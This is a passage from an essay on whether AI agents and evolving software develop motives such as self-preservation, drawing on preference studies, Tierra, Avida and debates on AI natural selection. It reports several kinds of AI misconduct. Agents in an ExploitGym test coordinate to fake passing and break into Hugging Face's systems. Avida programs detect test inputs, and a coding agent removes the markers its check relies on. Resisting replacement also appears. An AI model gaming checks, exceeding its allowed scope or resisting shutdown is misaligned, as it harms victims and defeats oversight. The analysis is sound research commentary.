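A lasting motive should affect more than one kind of choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such consistency by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers repeated each question with the order reversed. If a model always answered A regardless of the order, they counted it as indifferent between the two outcomes.

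They then tried to fit all of a model's answers to one scale. Each outcome has an average utility μ, which is how highly the model ranks it, and a variance σ², which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the parrot has an average of 1, a new bicycle has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking accounts for most of the answers.

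As models became larger, the fit improved, and the models became more decisive and contradicted themselves less. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. They also report some disturbing values, including cases in which a model valued itself above people.

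This is good evidence that a model's answers are not haphazard. It is much weaker evidence that the model cares about the outcomes, because the model gives up nothing by choosing A and its choice doesn't make the outcome more likely. Someone who knows *Pride and Prejudice* well could answer hundreds of such questions as Mr Collins, and her answers would be highly consistent but wouldn't be her own preferences. Larger models may simply be better at keeping a character consistent.

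Reordering the options is also a small change compared with those that affected shutdown and attacks. To test whether a ranking is stable, researchers would have to ask for it in other formats and languages, allow the model to say that it has no preference, and give it other characters to play. They would then have to check whether the ranking predicts what the model does when it works as an agent. If a model rates its own existence above a person's on a questionnaire but accepts shutdown whenever its work is finished, its stated preference has little effect on what it does.

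### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the attack was real, it provides a kind of evidence that simulations cannot. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts and tens of thousands of messages. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the report describes as highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

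The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret code, and the instructions said that any other method would fail. But an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. They believed, however, that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scoring did not examine the record, so they could have submitted the codes without the attack.

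The investigators had an AI system classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

- information about the scorer or access to it: 97
- solutions to the task, or records of other agents' work: 89
- shared equipment or passwords: 66
- helping other agents: 21

The remaining categories were exploration, assignments from other agents and resetting the practice program. None of them was staying in operation.

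Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash them or make them fail their task, because the results would help others cheat. One agent with a large computing budget left worried that it would forfeit its chance of success, then decided that this chance was already close to zero and agreed. Another abandoned a risky experiment just before submitting its work, because it judged that the risk of failing its own task outweighed the benefit. Both treated continuing to run as useful for what they could still achieve. An agent with a strong drive to survive would not agree to end its run merely because its task was probably lost.

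The evidence therefore points much more to the task than to survival, although the agents tried to pass by any method, while OpenAI had asked them to use one particular weakness. They had identified attacking Hugging Face as out of scope, and ethical doubts rarely stopped them. They seem to have had a tendency before the test to seek a passing score even against the instructions. Training that rewarded scores could have produced this tendency, but the investigators did not examine how it arose. The help that agents gave one another may also have come from training, since developers had trained them to collaborate in some situations.

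These agents come closer than those in the simulations to showing that they care about something. They worked at one aim for days, took risks for it, and kept pursuing it against their instructions. Some also sacrificed their own success to help other agents. But they did this in only one kind of test, so nobody knows whether they would seek a passing score or help other agents in unrelated work.

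The findings have weaknesses too. Wijk and colleagues had six days to do the work and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not check its classification of motives in detail.

The attack makes one of Boudry's arguments harder to extend to newer systems. He had argued that the model in the blackmail experiments was only generating text, because it was not forming plans or following their consequences over time. The agents in July did both, and divided the work among hundreds of participants. They may still have been playing hackers, since a hacking test invites that role, but the attack had real victims. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. A reader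 replied that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. Both can be right, because an agent trying to complete a task can break into a company's computers without fearing death.

### How to tell a motive from a role

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the story and the stakes independently. Suppose an agent is sorting invoices and learns that its run is about to end for good. In some trials nobody else will finish the invoices, while in others a reliable colleague will, so that the agent's survival makes no difference to the work. Some trials mention the shutdown in a dull maintenance notice, and others surround it with villains, secrets and a countdown. The explanations make different predictions:

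| | Dull notice, work would be lost | Dull notice, colleague takes over | Dramatic story, colleague takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the task | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| Plays the threatened machine | Accepts | Accepts | Resists |
| Cares about staying on | Resists | Resists | Resists |

Anthropic's trials with replacement alone resemble the case in the last column. GPT-4.1 accepted replacement, as a system pursuing a task would, but Claude Opus 4 resisted, which fits either playing a role or caring about being replaced. The test in the middle column would distinguish between these two explanations because it removes both the drama and the unfinished work. A model may also combine these tendencies, so researchers would have to compare how much each change alters the rate of resistance.

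The experiment should also measure how much of its work the agent would sacrifice to survive. The agent might be able to keep running only by misfiling some of the invoices, and the researchers could raise the number until it accepted being shut down. They could also let it save a different agent by misfiling the same number, to see whether it values its own survival in particular. They would have to repeat these trials in unrelated jobs, such as booking travel or repairing software, with nothing to suggest a test. Claude Opus 4 suspected a test in most runs when Anthropic raised that possibility, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would spoil the comparison.

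The last step would be to try to remove the motive. Researchers could train the agent to accept shutdown while it sorts invoices, then test it while it books travel. If it accepted shutdown there too, the training had probably changed a general tendency. If it still made sacrifices to keep running, the training had changed only how it behaves when sorting invoices. If the resistance also returned during invoice sorting after the training stopped, the motive would have recovered from an attempt to remove it, which is the sign hardest to explain as a response to a story.

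## Do self-replicating programs left to evolve come to care about anything?

The language models in these experiments got their tendencies from training. A *self-replicating system* causes further copies of itself, which may go on to do the same. Such a system could acquire tendencies without training, because a variant that copies itself faster becomes more common even if nobody rewards it. If one variant multiplies by 1.00 each generation and another by 1.01, the ratio of the second to the first grows by a factor of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, over 1,000 generations. If the second began as one copy for every million of the first, it would make up 2 per cent of the total by then, and 99.8 per cent after another 1,000 generations.

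This arithmetic doesn't imply that evolving software would come to want to survive, though some writers infer that it would. It implies only that traits which aid copying will spread, and those traits need not include motives. The RNA in the test tube had none, and neither does a flu virus, which spreads because the cells it enters copy it.

What spreads may not even be good for the individual. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse lineages whose members all face the same uncertain conditions. Suppose a seed can sprout early or late. In 70 per cent of years, early seeds leave two offspring each and late ones leave none, and in the other years it is the reverse. Each seed has better prospects if it sprouts early, but a lineage whose seeds all did so would die out in the first bad year. If a fraction *f* of the seeds sprout early, the lineage's typical growth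 per generation is

2 × *f*^0.7 × (1 − *f*)^0.3.

A seed lineage's long-run growth factor per year is 1.00 when half its seeds sprout early, 1.09 when 70 per cent do, and 0.93 when 90 per cent do. Selection therefore favours the lineage in which 30 per cent of seeds sprout late, even though sprouting late gives each of those seeds worse odds, and this doesn't require any seed to have preferences.

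### Parasites and programs that play dead

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself, and released it into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copies sometimes contained errors, and Tierra also altered instructions at random. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs, generally the oldest first, though it removed faulty ones sooner. Ray designed the computer and the reaper, but he didn't score the programs or choose which would reproduce, so the selection was blind.

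Parasites soon appeared. One had only 45 instructions and no copying routine. It searched nearby memory for the copying routine of another program, its host, and used that to copy itself. It copied faster because it was shorter, but it depended on having hosts nearby. Hosts then evolved that parasites could not exploit, and later programs evolved that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the copying routine of one of these later programs, the routine looked up its own program's location again, so the parasite spent its processing time copying that program.

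The programs had no internal state that ranked one outcome above another, though an observer could easily describe what they did as theft and revenge. Their instructions led to more copies in that particular memory, which is all the copying argument requires.

Avida, which Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown began to develop at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, gives experimenters more control. Each program has its own memory, and experimenters can give extra processing time to programs that perform particular operations on numbers. Programs given more time copy themselves sooner, so experimenters can favor the traits they choose, which is close to domestication. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine logical operations, with the largest reward for the hardest. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none when it was the only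 one rewarded.

Ofria once tried to stop Avida programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he ran the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rate held steady at first, then rose. The programs had evolved not to copy when they received inputs that appeared only in the test. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those of the main environment, and the programs evolved to use random inputs to determine whether they performed the operations that sped up their copying. A program that performed one of these operations half the time could pass a single test half the time and still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main environment.

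Joel Lehman and colleagues tell the story in "The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (2020). It is a good warning to anyone who tests evolving software, but it isn't evidence that the programs wanted to deceive Ofria. His test removed every variant that copied quickly on the test inputs, so the only fast copiers left were those that behaved differently on those inputs. Likewise, a language model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test might not be planning to deceive anyone.

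Ray and the developers of Avida started with a program that could already copy itself. In "Computational Life" (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started with random bytes. They filled a simulated soup with about 131,000 strings, each 64 bytes long, and only ten of the possible byte values worked as instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. The researchers did not program in any measure of fitness. In about 40 per cent of runs, strings that copied themselves over their partners arose within 16,000 rounds and took over the soup. This could happen even without random mutation, because the strings altered one another.

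No replicators emerged when the programs ran in a more minimal language, where even a handwritten self-copying program has to be longer. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, Agüera y Arcas compares what happened in the soup with major changes in the history of life, in which things that once replicated separately combined and began to replicate only as a whole. He also regards AI as part of the same self-perpetuating process. That may be a fair account of how complexity grows, but the strings in the soup, like Ray's parasites, have no motives.

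### An evaluator in the genes

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman gave evolving programs something closer to a motive. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), they asked whether a program could learn if natural selection were the only feedback. Learning usually requires some signal of success, but much of the information from an animal's senses shows only very indirectly how well it is doing. The paper suggests that evolution may be able to turn this information into signals the animal can learn from.

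Ackley and Littman's simulated agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, walls that injured them, carnivores that hunted them and trees to hide in. An agent died if it ran out of energy or health. According to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, an agent that stored enough energy either cloned itself with mutations or mated with a neighbour. Selection was blind here too, because nobody chose the parents.

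Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the agent sensed into a move. The evaluation network turned the same information into a number rating how good the situation was. Learning made a move more likely in similar situations if the rating rose afterward, and less likely if it fell. Learning could change the action network, but the evaluation network stayed the same for life.

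Thirty-five years later, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world because the original paper had left out many of its settings. In their version, a plant four squares away registers as 0.5 and a plant on the next square as 1.0. If an agent's evaluator gives plants a positive weight, each step towards one raises the rating, so the agent learns to approach plants. An agent born with a negative weight learns to avoid its food and is likely to starve before reproducing. Selection can therefore improve the evaluator without anyone telling the agents what is good for them.

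Ackley and Littman compared these agents with four other populations. In one the agents learned but did not evolve, in another they evolved but did not learn, in a third their networks never changed, and in the last they moved at random. Evolution and learning together did best, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo included the same comparisons. They also tested agents controlled by a short list of adjustable rules instead of a neural network. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any population that was still alive after 2,000 steps. These are the average survival times, in steps:

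| | Neural network | List of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| No change | 905 | Not tested |

Populations that moved at random lasted 864 steps, slightly longer than neural networks that evolved without learning.

Evolved evaluators can explain only a small part of these results. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection had not improved their evaluators, but they still outlasted the agents with unchanging networks by 109 steps. Perhaps learning from even a poor evaluator keeps an agent from endlessly repeating a bad move. Adding evolution gained only another 61 steps, some of which may have come from better action networks. But 2,000 steps allow few generations, so the rebuilt world is a poor guide to what evolution would do in the long run.

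### What happened to the evaluator

Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond their original time limit. At first its agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but later generations increasingly approached them from birth. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning can guide evolution even when parents do not pass on what they have learned.

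In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed how this works in a simple simulation. Each individual had 20 switches, and only one setting of all 20 gave any benefit. A random guess had about a one in a million chance of finding it. Genes fixed some of the switches and left others open, and each individual had 1,000 tries at setting the open ones. With ten switches correctly fixed and ten open, 1,024 combinations remain, and the chance of finding the right one is about 62 per cent. With twelve correctly fixed and eight open, it is about 98 per cent. Individuals that found the setting sooner left more offspring, so correctly fixed switches became more common. Without learning, an individual with twelve correct switches would have done no better than one with none.

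In Ackley and Littman's population, the Baldwin effect had a drawback. Once agents approached plants and avoided carnivores from birth, they depended less on learning, so a faulty evaluator harmed them less. Suppose mutations made an agent's evaluator rate carnivores as good. If the agent fled from carnivores by instinct, it would seldom get close enough to learn to approach them, and it would survive to pass on the fault. Ackley and Littman called this shielding, because good inherited behaviour protects a bad evaluator from selection, and they linked the population's eventual extinction to it.

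A system that learns quickly from a bad evaluator may do worse than one that hardly learns. Lo and Zhao prove a version of this for agents that generate variants of themselves and keep those that an evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, because it acts on what actually happens to the agents, but this may take a long time and requires some lineage with a better evaluator to survive.

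### Is an evolved evaluator a care?

Ackley and Littman's evaluator has some features of a care. It lasts for the agent's whole life and applies in every situation. It also combines food, danger and injury in one rating, so the agent can learn trade-offs between them.

But the agents do not defend the evaluator. If an experimenter changed its weights halfway through an agent's life, the agent would start learning from the new ones. The evaluator is a reward function encoded in the genes. It rates what has already happened but does not choose the agent's moves, so an agent with a shielded evaluator may flee from something the evaluator rates highly.

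Its origin does not make it different in kind from a reward function an engineer chose. If someone typed the same weights into a new program, the program would behave the same way, as the chance copy of the warehouse robot would.

The agents' problem was also easy in one respect. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that the evaluator received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely decided whether the agent lived and bred. A real animal has no such gauge of its fitness, so Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such inputs. One of their worlds amounts to a row of four switches, and each action flips one of them. An agent gains fitness when exactly two switches are on and loses it when three or four are on. It can sense the switches, but it gets no signal of which arrangements are good.

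In some of these worlds, the populations evolved what Batali and Grundy call motivation systems, which estimated the effects of actions on fitness fairly accurately. The systems also had consistent distortions, which often made the agents' behaviour more successful. For example, an agent gains nothing with no switches on or only one on, but with one on it is a single flip from a gain. An evaluator that overrated having one switch on would lead even a short-sighted agent towards that gain, much as a penalty for thirst helped Singh and colleagues' simulated animals to eat.

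Batali and Grundy also argue that learning cannot supply all of an animal's motivation. An animal needs a standard for judging what it learns. If it learned that standard too, it needed an earlier one to judge that learning, and so on without end unless at least one standard is innate. The argument is sound, but it requires only that the standard come from outside the system's own learning. An engineer can therefore give a robot its standard, as natural selection does for an animal.

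### Robots that hide food and share it

The roboticist Dario Floreano and the biologist Laurent Keller evolved the neural networks that control small wheeled robots. They scored each robot and made the next generation from the best performers' networks, with mutations, so the selection was artificial, as in domestication.

In a 2009 study by Sara Mitri and colleagues, robots scored points by finding a food source and staying near it, but there wasn't enough space there for all of them. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. At first the robots switched their lights on at random, but as they got better at finding food, they gathered around it and made it the brightest spot in the arena. Robots then evolved to head for the light. Lighting up near food now attracted competitors for the limited space, so the robots evolved to do it less. They never stopped completely, because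 as the light became a poorer guide to food, other robots followed it less, and lighting up did a robot little harm.

In a 2011 study led by Markus Waibel, simulated robots in groups of eight pushed small discs to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for a disc or share it among the other seven. The experiment tested a rule that the biologist William Hamilton had proposed in 1964, according to which selection favours helping when

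*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the others, and *r* is how closely related they are. If sharing costs 1 point and gives the others 4 in total, it should spread when *r* is above 0.25. The researchers varied the relatedness within groups and the ratio of cost to benefit over 500 generations, and sharing evolved almost exactly where the rule predicted.

Both the robots that reporters called liars and the ones that shared their points had fixed networks connecting sensors to wheels and lights, with no learning and no evaluator. The robots that shared did not respond to how the others were doing. Hamilton's rule explains why a robot with no concerns would give its points away just as well as it explains how selection could favour concern for relatives in an animal that has concerns.

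### When selection would favour cares

These experiments suggest that selection favours an evaluator only where fixed behaviour isn't good enough, as in some changing environments. If the environment stays the same, genes can fix the best response, as they came to do in Ackley and Littman's population. An evaluator is most useful when the same things stay good for the animal but the ways of getting them vary, as with the water that Singh and colleagues' animals had to find in each life. If what is good for the animal also changes, an inherited evaluator will soon be wrong.

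Other evolving creatures can provide this kind of change. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so the best reward function keeps changing. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), a simulated population that keeps replenishing itself adjusts its own rewards as it lives, and its behaviour changes to meet new challenges.

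Competing needs are another reason to have an evaluator. Ray's programs had only one thing to do, so they had nothing to weigh. An agent that has to eat, avoid carnivores and decide when to leave a tree benefits from a common scale for comparing its options, as Spurrett's antelope does.

Selection can also improve an evaluator only if the agent can learn during its life or plan ahead, because otherwise the evaluator's ratings have no effect on behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly found in simulations that learning itself is less likely to evolve where conditions hardly change, or where animals die too young to make up for the time they spent exploring. Where learning is beneficial, it can evolve from very simple ancestors. In one set of experiments, digital organisms whose ancestor could neither move nor learn evolved to follow trails of nutrients and then to learn what the cues along them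 meant.

Even these conditions may not be enough. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), thousands of agents lived on a large grid for a million steps without a reset. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy high enough for long enough, so it had to compete for food. The agents evolved workable ways of foraging without a reward function. Each had a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and so may let an agent adjust to its surroundings without a separate evaluator.

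Ackley and Littman built an evaluator into their agents, and evolution then set its weights. The same is true of most of Batali and Grundy's work on motivation. These experiments are therefore good evidence that selection can tune a motive, but much weaker evidence that it would produce the machinery for having one. Selection did produce that machinery in animals, but it had far more time and far richer bodies to work with.

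For an evaluator to amount to caring, the system would also have to defend it. Selection would favour this if something else could benefit from changing the evaluator. Tierra's hosts evolved defences because parasites used their copying routines. Agents would face a similar threat if rivals could rewrite their evaluators, for example to make them value feeding those rivals. No experiment described here let one agent alter another's evaluator, so it is not surprising that none of the agents evolved to guard their own.

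### Is self-perpetuation the only real drive?

The writer Jamie Freestone argues that self-perpetuation comes before other goals, and that people who worry about machine self-preservation are wrong to treat it as a means to them. He reasons that anything that fails to keep itself going disappears before it can do anything else, so other apparent goals last only if they help it keep going. His example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. When many of these bacteria crowd together in the squid's light organ, a signalling chemical they release builds up and they start to glow. The light hides the squid from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria. Freestone infers that glowing is a way for the bacteria to perpetuate themselves.

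He admits that part of the argument is a tautology, and says that even survival is not a goal in the full sense. The tautology gives a condition that a system has to meet, which is different from a drive. A marathon runner has to keep breathing to finish, but breathing isn't why she runs. A machine may also last without doing anything to preserve itself, because its owners repair it.

Copying and surviving can also conflict. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch, so she does not pursue self-perpetuation in the sense of her own survival. Self-perpetuation in the sense of spreading her genes explains why her behaviour evolved but not what motivates her, as with the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. Ackley and Littman's evaluators likewise rated plants, carnivores, energy and health, and had no input for the number of descendants.

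Freestone himself lists exceptions. Predators sometimes eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, parasites can be too deadly to spread, and almost every species that ever lived is extinct. He thinks a powerful AI could likewise destroy people in pursuit of some doomed aim and then stop working for lack of electricity. This fear is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the claim that a system must be good at preserving itself before it can pursue any particular task.

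In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas argues against Bostrom's view that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. He imagines several superintelligent machines that make paper clips. One accidentally loses this goal and keeps only the goal of existing. Because it no longer uses resources to make paper clips, it gradually outgrows the others. Berglas compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point.

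If making paper clips reduced the machines' growth by 1 per cent, the accident would give the altered machine roughly the advantage in the opening example. If it started as one machine in a million, its descendants would make up half the total after about 1,400 generations. But a machine that preserved itself only to make paper clips would have no reason to go on if it lost that goal, and might stop. It would outgrow the rest only if the accident left intact, or created, a separate drive to acquire resources.

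A machine that wanted as many paper clips as possible in the long run could also avoid the disadvantage by putting everything into growth now and making the paper clips later. A rival that didn't want paper clips would then have no advantage. The machines might also check their copies for errors and remove any that had changed. This would limit the variation that Lewontin's conditions require, and software can copy itself far more exactly than a bacterium can. Berglas is right that selection would gradually remove goals that divert resources from growth, provided that the machines vary, compete and pass on their differences, but it doesn't follow that a single drive to exist underlies all their goals.

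### Robotic Park

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagines a place where most of the conditions for caring about something would hold. Robotic Park is a walled area of jungle and ruined city with a robot factory at its center. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners use its 3D printers to make more robots like themselves. The US Army runs the park to evolve the ultimate soldier.

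The robots' surroundings would keep changing as their rivals improved. They would have to weigh power, repairs, danger and access to the printers against one another. If they could also learn during their lives, selection would favour robots that found damage bad and power good before they had worked out why. Some might evolve to resist tampering, since a robot that could reprogram its enemies would soon control the factory. These motives would be much closer to caring than anything in Tierra.

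The robots' motivations might not include a strong wish to survive. A winner could print thousands of robots with the same program, making their relatedness, *r* in Hamilton's rule, equal to 1. Selection would then favour a robot that destroyed itself whenever this let more than one extra copy reach the printers. Worker bees die defending the hive even though they are less closely related to each other than these robots would be. The park could well produce robots that care a great deal about their own kind but have little concern for their own survival.

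Letting robots evolve in the park would be an odd way to get soldiers, because soldiers have to follow orders and a robot there gains nothing by following them. If an order kept a robot away from the printers, obeying would leave it with fewer descendants. The officers could correct this by choosing which robots may use the printers, but then they would be breeding the robots, not leaving them to evolve on their own.

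## Are today's AI systems bred by people or evolving on their own?

AI companies resemble breeders because they decide which models to copy, develop further or withdraw, much as the officers in Robotic Park could decide which robots used the printers. But the need to keep up with rivals may leave companies little choice about what to breed. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies exposes AI to natural selection, and that this will favour selfish systems.

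### Competition as natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects AI to meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI agents vary in their goals and their skill at planning. New agents resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and data. Some agents spread more widely than others, perhaps because they are cheaper or more accurate. In his view, none of this requires an agent to reproduce. Web browsers evolved in the same sense. As people abandoned Internet Explorer, Microsoft moved to a browser built on the same technology as its rival, Chrome.

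Hendrycks then considers which agents would spread. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught. He expects the second agent to do better in general because it has more options. Similarly, an AI that would be a nuisance to remove from a company's daily work is more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to switch off. A generation of software could last minutes, so such differences might quickly change the whole population of AI systems.

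Whether the lawbreaking agent does better depends on how often the authorities catch it. Suppose a crime earns a company 100 and the fine is 1,000. If the authorities catch 5 per cent of such crimes, the expected fine is 50 and the crime is profitable on average. If they catch 20 per cent, the expected fine is 200 and the honest agent makes more money. This is consistent with Hendrycks's view, since he recommends regulation among other remedies.

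Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in an unusual sense. A system is selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a human is. The washing machine would also count as selfish, because it spread at the expense of laundresses. Hendrycks adds that selfishness need not include self-preservation, as with worker bees that die for their hive. So even if he is right about which AI systems will spread, those systems may not care about surviving or anything else.

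### Which way a trait moves

The mathematics behind Hendrycks's account is the Price equation, named after George Price, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is a model's score for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if models with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term accounts for any change in score, Δ*z*, between a model and its successors.

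Suppose three models have docility scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Customers like docile models, so developers base one successor on the first, two on the second and three on the third. Average docility is 0.5 and the average number of successors is 2. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of the two averages:

(0.2 + 1.0 + 2.4)/3 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

If the successors are faithful copies, the second term is zero, and average docility rises by 0.2/2 = 0.1, to 0.6. If customers reverse their preferences, so that the models leave 3, 2 and 1 successors, the covariance is −0.2 and average docility falls to 0.4.

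Lewontin's conditions hold both when people breed a population and when it evolves on its own, so we can't tell from AI meeting them whether it will become more or less docile. That depends on what selection favors and who controls reproduction, as Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

People can still push a trait in a direction they never chose. In the second case, customers may care only about speed, and the fastest models may be the least docile. Or customers may choose the docile models, as in the first case, while developers make each successor 0.1 less docile by training it to be more independent. The second term is −0.1, which cancels the whole gain.

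### Dogs, cats and companies

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to establish that selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient.

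Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In typical Darwinian evolution, individuals copy themselves accurately but with some variation, lineages change in small steps, and individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. AI development fits this pattern less well. Engineers borrow ideas from rivals and from old systems, so lines of descent become tangled, although this also happens in bacteria, which swap genes. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that engineers can partly predict what a change will do and choose which results to keep.

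Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix. People mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, he says, so it is easy to regard nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection. But dairy farmers compete too, and their cows are still domesticated. Competition makes the farmers breed harder for what buyers want, in this case milk. Whether the same pressure makes AI dangerous therefore depends on what AI's buyers want.

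Airlines are a hopeful example. They compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich point out that security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to legal settlements that helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They make a similar argument about nuclear power, though they admit that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its engineers understand it less well. Another difference is that a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI agent that quietly breaks the law for its owner harms somebody else. Competition is likely to remove faults that harm customers, but it may preserve those that benefit them at other people's expense.

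A domesticated population can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. A domesticated population goes feral when people no longer control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such systems could become selfish and resist being switched off if they also varied and competed over many generations.

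AI systems might also plan their own successors. Boudry and Friederich say this would not be blind selection, since the systems would choose which changes to keep. They also doubt that a superintelligent machine would leave its future to chance. They may be right about one machine working alone. But if many such machines competed, each could plan carefully and the population could still change in ways none of them had planned, as happens with companies in a market.

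### The biologists' warning

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warn that evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve, may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment, as it did among Ray's programs in Tierra. The distinction is close to that between domesticated and feral AI. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* goes further, claiming that modern AI already meets the conditions for evolution. But a population can meet those conditions while people control its breeding, as they do with dogs.

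Evolving AI could be dangerous without being very intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the article, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain yet manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than animals because it could pass on what it learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

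Boudry discusses the example that seems closest to an ecosystem, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each of which is a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. The evolutionary loop works like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
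2. The parent studies a record of its failures and proposes a change to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The altered agent takes a set of coding tests.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive and may become a parent itself.

The language model stays the same, so only the program around it evolves. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The other main benchmark, Polyglot, consists of exercises in several programming languages.

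Müller and colleagues think such techniques are bringing AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry rightly answers, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that people still decide what counts as success, because they chose both benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the rule for picking parents and could stop the process at any time. An agent that found a way to avoid deletion would gain no offspring, because neither benchmark rewards that.

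Yet people who set the test that decides which agents reproduce don't fully control what passes it. Zhang and colleagues also tried to breed agents that would stop claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent defeated that purpose by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on, and got a perfect score.

### Thousands of breeders

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with husbandry assumes central control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on, so many users, hobbyists and competitors affect which variants spread. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may then select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for getting past filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry.

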